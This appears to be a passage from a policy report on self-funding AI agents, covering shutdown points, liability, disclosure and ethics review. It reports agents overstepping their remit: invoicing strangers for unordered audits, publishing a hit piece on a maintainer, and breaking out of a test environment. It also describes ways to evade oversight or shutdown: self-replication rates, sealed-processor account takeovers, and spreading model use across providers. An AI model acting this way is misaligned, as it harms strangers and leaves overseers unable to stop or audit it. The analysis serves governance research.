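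A grant-maker has a better chance of getting something useful from a failed run, because the failure can be informative. The man in Poland who asked Manifund's donors for $8,000 wants to repeat his count of services that agents sell, which he could do even if his own agent ran out of money. A grant that only keeps an agent running produces nothing useful if the operator loses the records. The funder could reduce that risk by paying in stages and requiring the operator to publish the records from each stage before the next payment. With four payments of $2,000, an abandoned project would cost the funder about $2,000 instead of $8,000 before anyone noticed.

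Subscribers to a platform can rarely negotiate these terms, but before paying they can find out whether unspent credits are refundable and whether they can download the agent's files.

The operator may also want a more exciting experiment than the funders do. Pash kept his agent away from money and strangers for weeks, until he decided that "harmless is boring". SolanaFloor reports that he advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do. He wrote that after the accident, every insult led to more trading and more fees for the wallet, and that the agent's post about its mistake had 600,000 impressions by the end of the day.

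Some traders wondered whether he had staged the accident. His detailed account of the crash makes that less likely, but the publicity is an incentive to stage such accidents even if this one was genuine. If the agent had checked its balance before the purchase, it would have sent treasure David about $300 of LOBSTAR, and hardly anyone would have heard about it.

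## Who can stop an agent and who is liable for it

Two email companies restricted Quinn, the invoice-writing agent, before its operator did. Stripe could also have frozen the account that sent the bills, and the company serving the Qwen model could have stopped answering the agent's requests. Each handled one part of the agent's activity, and only Bottleneck Labs could have seen all of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | Effect on the agent |
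|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, logs and accounts | End the program, rewrite the instructions, change the passwords | Stops at once |
| Host that rents out the machine | Use of the processor and network; unpaid bills | Shut down the machine | Stops, unless a copy runs elsewhere |
| Model provider | The text the agent sends to the model, and the replies | Refuse requests or close the account | Cannot plan anything without a model |
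| Bank or payment company | Amounts, payers, payees and disputes | Freeze money, refuse payments, cancel invoices | Runs until it has used up what it prepaid |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers on the public blockchain | Freeze coins, if the issuer has kept that power | Runs until it has used up what it prepaid |
| Email or social platform | Messages, sending volume and complaints | Limit or close the account | Keeps running but loses contact with customers |

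After the operator, the model provider can see the most of what an agent is doing, because nearly everything the agent considers passes through the model as text. But a provider has many customers, and the text from an agent drafting a bill for work nobody ordered looks much like the text from a bookkeeper asking for help with a real bill. Some agents have no outside provider. OpenLife's nyx ran on a local copy of its model, so only the researchers could have stopped it by cutting off its model.

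Blocking an agent's income stops it only slowly. The website checker on build or die could have kept running for about five weeks after a bank or payment company blocked its income.

Some developers have tried to remove these stopping points. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed people who build agents for blockchains and sealed processors. Several wanted agents that nobody could edit or manipulate after launch. *Trustless Autonomy* describes the result as unstoppable by design, but its interviews suggest that agents can still be stopped. One participant said that most agents today "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", meaning access to outside services such as the model. Another had built a kill switch into Spore.fun, so that the server stopped running an agent after its coin's market value had fallen for two weeks.

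Sealing the processor does little to change this. Allen and colleagues treat secrecy, protection from tampering and constant availability as separate properties, and they praise blockchains, rather than sealed processors, for the last. The owner of a sealed machine can't read the agent's secrets but can presumably still unplug the machine. One of the interviewed developers pointed out that proving the agent has stopped for good is harder, because it might restart elsewhere.

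### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide agents into four levels by how much they depend on a sponsor. They don't place the public experiments on this scale, so the last column of the table applies their definitions to what operators and researchers have reported.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it | Public experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsored | Uses tools while a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money | End the program or revoke its access | Almost all |
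| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own funds and covers its costs | Shut down its host or a key account | Spore.fun's surviving agent, if memecoin money counts |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies that carry on without it | Remove copies faster than they start | None |
| 4. Self-modifying | Also tests and installs changes to its own code as conditions change | No single party can reliably do so | None |

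Even the agents under the strictest survival rules are mostly at level 1. Those on build or die had their own wallets, which meets half of the requirements for level 2, but there is no good evidence that any of them covered its costs. The surviving Spore.fun agent comes closest. Qu and colleagues count revenue from any source toward breaking even, so memecoin proceeds would qualify.

Agents don't necessarily gain abilities in the order the levels are numbered. An automaton can copy itself and rewrite most of its code, which are abilities from levels 3 and 4, but no automaton has a documented income that would put it at level 2. An agent that copies itself before it can cover its costs only runs out of money sooner. If solido's agent, which had enough money for 25 days, had started a second copy on its first day, the two would have run out after 12 and a half days.

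For an agent that can afford to copy itself, Qu and colleagues give a condition under which its lineage persists:

> rate at which new copies start > rate at which others remove copies

Suppose that, on average, each copy of an agent starts another every ten days and hosts remove each copy after 20 days. Copies then start twice as fast as they disappear, so their number tends to grow. But if these events happen at random, a lineage that begins with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, because hosts may find that copy or its first few descendants early. With ten copies already running, the chance falls to about one in a thousand, so a lineage is far easier to end in its first days than later.

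This calculation assumes that people find the copies one at a time. If they all depend on one company's model, the company can stop them all at once by closing their accounts, however fast they multiply.

Spore.fun is the only public experiment in which enough agents have started and stopped to allow a comparison. The project's own market rules and the snipers were enough to stop all 13 descendants of the original agent within five months, although nobody seems to have been trying to shut them down.

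The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether models have the skills they would need to replicate themselves. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success rates on these tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. It ran the tests before any of the 2026 models were released, so current models would probably score higher.

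Qu and colleagues expect that cloud companies and governments can make fully independent agents rarer but not eliminate them, and they warn that even a few could have a large effect. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay from September 2026, goes further and treats the arrival of such agents as inevitable. Its main example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could still have shut it down, but the company did not know what the agents were doing, which was also the problem at Bottleneck Labs.

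### American banks and outside agents

In October 2026, several American financial companies restricted agents by controlling access to accounts. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, and he named Muse, a personal assistant that Meta had launched a few weeks earlier. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab described similar blocks three days later, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The article counts four outright blocks, but its table lists three, because Wells Fargo left access open at the customer's risk. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 22 October that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents and that Bank of America was restricting them.

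These agents log in with a password the customer gives them, so the bank's systems treat them as the customer. They have the same permissions as the customer and no limits of their own, and there is no separate record of what they did. Most banks let approved apps read a customer's balance, or plan to, as long as the apps can't move money.

There is little public evidence that the agents disobey customers. Mills relies on unnamed sources, who said some agents attempted actions that appeared independent of their instructions. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, dropped the word "appear" when summarising this for the technology site Engadget the same day. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. No confirmed reports show customers losing money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks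 block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Schwab blocks agents only 10 to 20 times a week, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, thinks the number is low because few people use agents for their finances, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*.

The security concern is real, but banks also have a commercial reason to block every outside agent, because doing so protects deposits on which they pay little interest. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more, earning the customer at least $320 more a year on $10,000. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

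These restrictions would stop a survival agent that pays its bills by logging in to its owner's bank account, but only after it had used up what it had prepaid. They don't apply to an agent that holds stablecoins in its own wallet, so they may inadvertently push operators towards crypto, where payments are harder to reverse.

Bank of America is seeking a narrower safeguard. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. This would have caught an agent overspending on servers, but not Quinn's invoices, which were for incoming payments.

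Two of the banks have settled by contract who bears a loss. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo will treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Under Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access will similarly have authorised everything it does. These terms bind only the bank and its customer, so a stranger who receives a false bill has to rely on the general law.

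### One invoice under American and European law

If one of Quinn's $49 audit bills reached a programmer who shares a hobby project on GitHub and never ordered an audit, the law that applied to a lawsuit over the bill would depend largely on where the programmer lives. Such a lawsuit is hypothetical because Bottleneck Labs cancelled Quinn's invoices before anyone paid.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows unsolicited advertising by email if the message is honest about its origin and subject, makes clear that it is an advertisement, gives a postal address and offers a way to opt out. The rules are looser for a genuine bill, because the recipient has already agreed to the transaction. The programmer had agreed to nothing, so the invoice probably counted as an advertisement and broke the law, most obviously by not making clear that it was one.

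The Act defines the sender as the person who initiates a message and whose product the message promotes. Quinn isn't a person in law, and Stripe is probably covered by an exemption for routine conveyance, because it delivered the invoice automatically to an address that somebody else had supplied. The remaining candidate is Bottleneck Labs, since the agent, equipment and service were all its own. The penalty can exceed $50,000 per email, but only public authorities and internet access providers can sue under the Act, so the programmer would have to complain to one of them.

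A bill for work nobody ordered is also a false claim that the recipient owes money. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent to deceive. Wire fraud, the federal crime that covers false bills sent electronically, does require intent. Bottleneck Labs could fairly say it had none, because it learned about the invoices from complaints, but that would have been harder to argue if it had then left the invoices open. Congress requires an offer that looks like a bill to carry a notice that it isn't one, but only if the offer is sent by mail.

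European law is stricter about both the email and the bill. In the UK, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations forbid businesses to send marketing email to individuals who haven't consented, with an exception for existing customers. The rule applies to whoever transmits the message and whoever instigates it, so a company that told an agent to make money and gave it an email account would probably count as one or the other. The rule mostly doesn't cover email to company addresses.

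The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans, in all circumstances, marketing that contains an invoice and gives consumers the impression that they have already ordered the product. This describes Quinn's method almost exactly. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a matching ban. Under the directive, an authority can stop the practice without showing that the trader intended it. These bans protect only consumers, so a programmer who shared the code as part of a business would have to rely on the weaker rules on misleading advertising between companies.

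Data protection law applies because a named person's email address is personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK keeps in its own version, the controller is responsible, meaning the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Bottleneck Labs would be the controller even if Quinn decided whom to write to, because software can't be a controller and the company chose the purpose, making money, and supplied the browser, the email account and the Stripe account. The company would have had to tell the programmer where it got the address, no later than its first message, and to stop its marketing on request. It would have owed the same to any Europeans among the job seekers whose addresses G.R. Hawk collected. An operator outside Europe must follow these rules if it offers goods or services to people there, although a European regulator may struggle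 to collect a fine from it.

Negligence would probably help the programmer least. A claimant has to show that the operator owed a duty of care, broke it, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Carelessness might be easy to show, because Bottleneck Labs had doubted the wisdom of giving an agent email even before the August run and could hardly call the trouble unforeseeable. But courts in both countries rarely award damages in negligence for a stranger's purely financial loss, let alone for ten wasted minutes. If the programmer had paid the $49, reclaiming it as a payment made by mistake would be simpler than suing in negligence. A stranger whose files an agent deleted would have a much stronger negligence claim.

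### Whether autonomy excuses the operator

The operator's lack of knowledge helps it against a charge of wire fraud. It helps little elsewhere, because most of the other rules depend on whose message, product or data processing it was. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly somebody else's fault.

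After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit go ahead against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on liability.

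Both cases involved people who had chosen to use a chatbot. The operator's position ought to be worse when an agent invoices a stranger, who has made no such choice. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, also starts from the premise that the legal principal is a person or an institution, even when software carries out the action. It recommends agents that act within a set mandate and leave evidence of what they did. By that standard, an operator who gives an agent no limits has delegated badly but is still the principal.

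One developer told Hu, Liu and Rong that his team hadn't launched the coin linked to its agent but controlled whether the agent kept running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does." This is too broad as a general rule, because Stripe could also have cut Quinn off, and few people would hold Stripe liable for the whole experiment. The power to stop an agent is a better ground for liability when the same party also launched the agent, set its goal or knew about the harm.

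On iLands, both the user and PawLogic could be responsible for the same email. The user creates the agent and gives it a purpose, while PawLogic supplies its tools, model and email. CAN-SPAM allows a message to have more than one initiator, and European law recognises joint controllers. PawLogic is the more sensible target, since a user who has picked a name and a personality on a phone can't stop 50 other agents from writing to the same philosopher.

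The company that trained the model is a less likely defendant in the invoice case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it entitles people to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a false bill.

### When the operator has gone

All of this assumes that somebody can find the operator. Hu, Liu and Rong describe agents for which that may not be possible, and they explain the dilemma that leads people to build them. People who distrust an agent's operator have little reason to trust an agent that the operator can secretly alter or switch off. But if nobody can alter it or switch it off, people have to trust the language model instead, and nobody can step in when it makes things up or when an attacker corrupts the agent's memory.

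Liability is also hard to assign. Hu, Liu and Rong ask whether the law should pursue the developer who gave up control, the owners of the machines, the holders of tokens that govern the agent, or nobody. Courts have some experience with groups of token holders. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, an organisation run by votes of its token holders, to pay about $643,000 for breaking commodities law. Buyers of an ordinary memecoin have no vote, so it would be harder to hold them liable for what the agent does.

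Qu and colleagues consider giving the agent itself a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's. A victim could then sue it, a court could fine it or order it to stop, and a regulator could require it to carry insurance or post a bond (money held in advance to pay for harm). The agent wouldn't need human-like rights. They also warn that people could launch harmful agents on purpose and let the agents take the blame.

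Quinn started with $300. If it had been the only legal person responsible for its emails, Bottleneck Labs would have owed nothing, and Quinn's entire balance would not have covered the maximum American penalty for one email. Agents in survival economies would make especially poor defendants because they spend what they earn on computing, so the money would probably have gone to a cloud company by the time a victim won a judgment.

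Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, and to hold the people who enabled the agent or profited from it liable for whatever those funds don't cover, especially if they left out required safeguards. This seems right, though "enabled" should be defined narrowly. Every host enables its customers' agents, and if it were liable for all of them, it would have to inspect everything it runs. It would be fairer to hold a host liable only for what it allows to continue after a credible warning.

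Tracing the profits is easier, at least for now. Qu and colleagues expect early self-copying agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, since a developer gains little from an agent that keeps everything. A developer who collects that money is still a beneficiary, even if they stopped giving the agent instructions long ago.

A bond or insurance would protect victims even if the operator later disappeared, but someone has to pay for it upfront. Suppose one agent in a hundred causes $10,000 of harm each year. A fair premium would be $100 a year per agent, before the insurer's costs. That is nearly three times what "build or die" estimates for running a lightly active agent, and it would end many hobby projects. Insurers would have a reason to charge less for agents that can't email strangers, and they would want to know who the operator was before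 issuing a policy.

Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes the keeper. A similar rule for agents would prevent an operator from ending his liability by throwing away the password. Such a rule might be needed, since Hyperdimensional's essay mentions well-funded people who say they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents.

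Qu and colleagues doubt that liability will deter anyone acting from ideology or malice, particularly if launching an agent is cheap and anonymous. Hyperdimensional proposes an identification system for that case. Most agents would carry an identifier that leads to a responsible person. Agents without one could still trade lawfully, but those that committed crimes would be blacklisted and lose access to their assets. The essay opposes a complete ban, arguing that an agent with no lawful way to earn would turn to crime.

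That argument is stronger for agents that already exist and can't be stopped than for those somebody is about to launch, because a ban might prevent the launch. The essay also raises the possibility of blacklisting every ownerless agent that runs on a model with a bad record. The Bottleneck Labs runs suggest that this would be imprecise, because GPT 5.6 Sol behaved very differently towards strangers in July than in August.

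One developer in Hu, Liu and Rong's study suggested a compromise in which several people would each hold part of a shared key and could jointly freeze an agent or approve changes to it. No member could tamper with the agent alone, and victims would have someone to contact. But because the key holders could stop the agent and might know about the harm, they could be liable for failing to act. Few people would accept that risk without their own insurance.

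## What should be disclosed and how autonomy can be checked

A stranger who wants an agent to leave him alone needs to know who can switch it off, a potential funder needs to know where the money will go, and a reader of its results needs to know how much human help it had. An operator can publish a great deal for one group and nothing for another. Bottleneck Labs released full records of its August run on 5 September, which helped readers but came weeks too late for a programmer wondering why he had received a bill.

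### What to tell recipients, funders and readers

People whom an agent contacts didn't ask to take part and may spend only a few seconds on a message, so the message itself should state that an AI wrote it, who operates the agent, where the agent found the recipient's address, and how to reach a person. That contact should be an inbox the agent doesn't answer, because one agent, ColonistOne, replied to a complaint about itself. If the message asks for money to keep the agent running, it should also state who else can refill the balance.

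Funders need to know which costs the balance actually covers, who holds the keys to the wallet, and what happens to unspent money. They also need to know whether the operator owns any crypto token linked to the agent. A flat denial is useful too, such as the one that Nous Research, an AI developer, put in capital letters on its page about an agent called TEE_HEE.

Readers need the exact prompt, the model, a list of what people did to help, and the number of agents launched, which is easy to overlook. If each agent has a 5% chance of making a sale by luck, an operator who launches 20 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one sale. Publishing only the successful agent's log could then mislead readers, even if the log is accurate.

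Publishing an agent's full logs can harm the people it wrote to, since the logs may contain their addresses and angry replies. An operator can replace each name with a number. Readers could still see that person 212 got three emails a day without learning who that is.

### An agent whose operator nobody could find

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. Shambaugh describes the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the agent had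 accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

Although nobody has reported that this agent had to pay for its own computing, a survival agent with a hidden operator would cause the same problem. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI, but he had no one to ask to take the post down or stop the agent, which ran for six more days. He spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

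The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI had invented. This was also damaging, but he had someone to complain to. The site admitted the error and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent, whose operator had no reputation to lose.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent the agent only short messages, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Afterwards the operator told the agent "you should act more professional". The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

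Outsiders can't verify most of this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack post without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. Some of his evidence comes from the account's public activity, which ran day and night for 59 hours, with the post appearing about eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that a program was posting, but much weaker evidence that nobody told it what to post, because a ten-word message from the operator would not have changed the pattern.

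The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claims not to know when some of the more combative lines appeared. A dated history of the file, which Shambaugh had asked for, would have helped settle whether a person wrote them.

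He had also proposed a simple test for anyone who claimed to run the agent. The person would send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person currently controls the account, though not who controlled it earlier. An operator could use the test to answer complaints credibly while staying anonymous.

Somebody launched a memecoin called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story spreading. Shambaugh suspects opportunists were behind it, but because the operator was unknown, nobody could rule out that the attack was a way to sell coins.

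### The legal duty to say that one is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force six days earlier, postponed some other duties, but the law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency duties kept their August date.

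The rule clearly covers agents. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, lists them among the Commission's examples and explains that people must get the notice no later than the first interaction. For an agent that writes to strangers, that means the first email. Pinsent Masons describes an exception for cases where the person is obviously dealing with an AI, but a fluent message from "Quinn" offering a code audit would hardly qualify.

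The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. PawLogic seems to be the provider of iLands. Bottleneck Labs may also be a provider, and its agents were at work around 10 August, just after the duty began. Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up copy of the amended text shows that the Act covers providers outside Europe if they put a system into service in the Union. The Act also covers them if people use the system's output there. It is less clear whether an unwanted email read in Berlin counts as output used in the Union.

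Hobbyists have a partial exemption. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a person who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, the EU AI Act's term for a user with legal duties. The exemption doesn't cover providers, and releasing the code as open source doesn't remove the Article 50 duty. Someone who builds an agent at home and lets it email strangers may therefore have to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company.

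California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, is much narrower. It forbids intentionally using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover email. A separate law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. This could protect somebody who befriends an agent in the iLands app, but probably not a stranger who gets one email from it.

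Shambaugh needed to know who ran the agent, and none of these rules would have helped him because they only require an agent to disclose that it is an AI. European data protection law goes further where it applies, by requiring whoever is responsible for using a person's address to identify themselves.

### What a wallet and a log can prove

A public wallet provides limited evidence, even though anyone can read its balance and nobody can quietly alter it. dutchaiagency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we’re two* (2026) shows these limits. Its coding agents shared a wallet that started with about €100 in stablecoin, and their process was to stop when the balance reached zero. A web page displays their remaining runway, which the visitor's browser calculates from the balance on the blockchain.

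On 2 May the wallet held 113.89 USDC. Two days later somebody moved all but 0.0007 USDC to another address. The remainder would last about a minute at the agents' stated budget of €1 a day. According to a note in the post, the experiment continues under the same rules. The counter can be accurate and still no longer measure anything that determines whether the agents run.

The blockchain records the transfer, but not who decided to make it. The wallet's key is on one laptop, where scripts use it to sign payments. The public record would look the same if Leon, the human operator, had made the transfer himself, if he had told an agent to make it, or if an agent had made it unprompted.

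The balance was a poor guide to costs even before the transfer. The agents reported spending only 1 USDC in total, so somebody was probably paying for their models from other funds. The post also miscalculated the runway by treating dollars as euros. If the wallet started with the equivalent of €100 and had spent one dollar, the money would have lasted about 99 days, not 113. To its credit, the project names a human operator, links to the transfer and admits that it has no revenue.

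A complete log is better evidence of who decided something, because it contains everything the model read before it acted, including any operator instruction such as "send the invoices". A log can also show influences that nobody at the project intended. Masumori and colleagues report that sami, one of the OpenLife agents, built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one, so the idea was not entirely sami's.

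The operator usually keeps the experiment's log and can delete a line or publish only the runs that went well. One precaution is to publish a hash of the log every evening. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Readers can later recompute the hashes to see whether anyone has rewritten the log since.

A hash can't show that the log was complete when it was hashed. To check that, readers need records from companies that don't depend on the operator, such as an email provider's count of messages sent. If a log contained 2,700 emails and the provider had counted 2,797, readers would know that 97 were missing.

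### How TEE_HEE took over its own account

Even an honest log can't prove that the operator had no way of posting in the agent's name. In 2024 members of Nous Research and of Teleport, a project connected with the crypto research group Flashbots, tried to prove exactly that about TEE_HEE, which posted on X. They ran it inside a sealed processor, or trusted execution environment. Nous Research describes how they handed over the account:

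1. The builders gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery option, generated a new password inside the sealed processor and locked the builders out.
2. It then logged in to the X account, changed that password too, and made the email account from the first step the only address linked to it. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, so nobody could get back in through an old login.
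3. It obtained permission from X to read and post through the site's programming interface. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The wallet was simpler. The program generated the keys inside the processor and never sent them out.

Immediately after the password change, the processor issued a signed certificate. This contains a hash of the entire software image and its starting settings, the name of the X account, information on whether the hardware's security updates were current, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel, which made the processor. Anyone who wants to check the claim can read the public source code, build the software and compare the hashes. If they match, a known program took sole control of that account. The system allowed no administrator to log in, so the builders could switch the machine off but couldn't steer the program. (Three of the links that a checker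 would need were still placeholders marked "TODO" in the post, although it linked to the code and the measurement elsewhere.)

All of this rules out a person secretly typing posts into the agent's account, but it doesn't prove that the agent's language model generated them, because the model ran outside the sealed processor. The builders state that they trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model companies, to return the model's real answers. If someone at OpenRouter had substituted other text, the certificate would have looked the same.

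The builders also chose the prompt, the memory system and the schedule. A certificate can establish which prompt was in the software, but not how many others the builders tried or how much the chosen one dictated the agent's behavior. A program that posted sentences its author had written in advance could also have sole control of its account, and a reader would have to inspect the code to notice.

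The proof also covered only the first seven days. The program then revealed the passwords to the builders so that they could recover the account, and any later post could have come from a person. At one post every half hour, the program had exclusive control for 336 posts.

Nous Research concludes that an AI without such a certificate isn't an agent but "just a sophisticated puppet." That confuses sole control of an account with independent decision-making. An agent that shares its password with its operator may still choose every word it posts, and TEE_HEE posted on a timetable set by people even though it alone controlled its account.

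Exclusive control can also harm bystanders. If MJ Rathbun alone had held its blog's passwords, its operator could have switched off the machine, but couldn't have removed the attack on Shambaugh without waiting for the passwords or persuading the blog's host to take it down. For an agent that contacts strangers, a complete log is usually more useful than a sealed account, because the most important thing is that somebody can investigate a complaint and act on it.

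### What projects have published

The projects differ a lot in what they let outsiders examine.

| Project | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, August run | Downloadable traces of each agent's messages, tool calls and recorded reasoning | That the traces are complete and that there were no other runs |
| build or die | Each agent's spending, deposit, wakings and paid calls | Who paid for the calls, and how much the owners helped |
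| OpenLife | The agents' websites and posts; the researchers' description of their help | How often people helped; the underlying code |
| dutchaiagency | Wallet transactions, a code repository and the runway counter | Who signs the payments and who pays for the models |
| TEE_HEE | Source code and the processor's certificate | The model's answers and the reasons for choosing the prompt |

Readers can learn things from published figures that an operator doesn't point out. The deposits on build or die are odd amounts just above $15. An agent called bridge-tracker had a deposit of $15.31 and 32 paid calls at one cent each, contract-reader had $15.20 and 20 calls, and price-feed had $15.19 and 19 calls. So the "deposit" is probably $15 from the owner plus whatever the agent had earned. If that is right, the platform's eight highest-spending agents had earned $1.02 between them and spent $51.73,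 so their sales covered about 2% of their costs, although build or die answers the question of whether agents can earn money with "Yes — and many do."

OpenLife is more open about human help than most such experiments. Masumori and colleagues name the kinds of help they gave, and they acknowledge that they kept changing the software during the run and that the agents could find out about the experiment. They don't report how often people intervened. They are cautious about releasing the code because they reasonably worry about misuse of agents that modify themselves, but publishing a dated list of interventions would carry much less risk.

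The OpenLife agents also looked for a way to tell an autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model and passes off its answers as an autonomous agent's. Sami proposed a "proof of life", which the others adopted. An agent would have to show that it had passed an authentication check by itself, that it had run continuously on its own budget, and that established agents recognised it as the same agent as before. For the last requirement, the agents sign hashes of one another's memories.

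A scheme that combines authentication checks, budgets, signatures and memory-file hashes is better suited to checking that an agent is still the one its peers knew before than to proving that no person is involved. A person can help with an authentication check or pay into a budget. The signatures depend on the judgment of other agents, and one person could run several of those agents. A hash of a memory file can't show who wrote the memories.

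### A one-page disclosure form

Full traces are valuable, but few people will read them. The seven agents in the August run made 27,053 tool calls, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 75 hours. A one-page form would give recipients, funders and readers the main facts and list what to look up.

The form below covers the run that Bottleneck Labs published in September. It combines the company's own figures with the exact inference cost from etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). The last column lists what someone would still have to find in the traces or ask the company.

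| Item | Entry | Still to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and contact | Bottleneck Labs | A named person who handles complaints |
| Models and prompt | Seven models, including Qwen 3.8, Grok 4.5, Muse 1.2 and GPT 5.6 Sol; "Make as much money as you can, starting now." | Any further instructions around that sentence |
| Money in | $2,100 from the operator; $0 from customers; $5 that one agent paid itself, not counted | Nothing |
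| Money out | $359.80 from the agents' accounts; $2,833.35 for inference, paid by the operator | Each agent's balance, since etailment mentions overdrawn accounts; equipment, software services and staff time |
| Human interventions | Staff set up the machines and accounts, halted two agents, cancelled the invoices and disabled the email addresses | Dates and times; any help or repairs during the run |
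| Stopping rule | 72 hours; no stop at a zero balance | Whether a rule for halting an agent early existed beforehand |
| Contacts made | 2,797 emails; invoices totalling $12,431, of which 50 came from Quinn | How many different people; how many messages admitted to coming from an AI |
| Complaints | Emails to the company, replies asking the agent to stop, and a public thread on Hacker News | The number of complaints and how long the company took to act |
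| Final result | 11 genuine visitors, no users, no revenue and a loss of $3,193.15 | Nothing |

The company could probably fill in most of the last column in an afternoon, because it has the traces and controlled the mailboxes. The number of people contacted matters most. Sending one email to each of 2,797 people is a different kind of nuisance from sending several to each of a few hundred, and readers can't tell from the total which happened.

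Operators should publish the contact, prompt and stopping rule, with a date, before launch. Otherwise an operator could halt a failing agent on the second day, or let a promising one run for an extra week, and claim that this was the plan.

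## Safeguards and review before agents meet the public

A disclosure form describes what an operator is doing, but nobody has to decide whether the operator should be doing it. At universities, an ethics board usually makes that decision before a study begins. The same kind of review might apply to these trials if they count as research on human subjects.

### Whether strangers are research subjects

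The Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with human subjects, covers systematic investigations that are meant to produce general knowledge and in which an investigator obtains information about living people, for example by interacting with them. Bottleneck Labs' experiment was at least partly about how people behave, since it tested whether strangers would pay and its main result was that nobody bought anything. The lab could still say that it was studying software and that the people its agents emailed were bystanders rather than subjects.

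The Common Rule covers only research that federal agencies carry out or fund, so it would not apply to a privately funded trial. Many universities extend similar rules to all their staff. But a company that pays for its own trial has no ethics board unless it sets one up or hires one, and a hobbyist working alone has no institution to review the plan.

Ethics review is inconsistent even among academics. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Studying existing posts is also less intrusive than writing to people.

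In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says that if researchers wanted to skip consent, she would check that the risks were no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth it. Researchers must also debrief people as soon as possible by telling them about the study, explaining why nobody asked for their consent, and letting them withdraw their data. If the study takes place inside a community, researchers need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would ask a school before studying its pupils.

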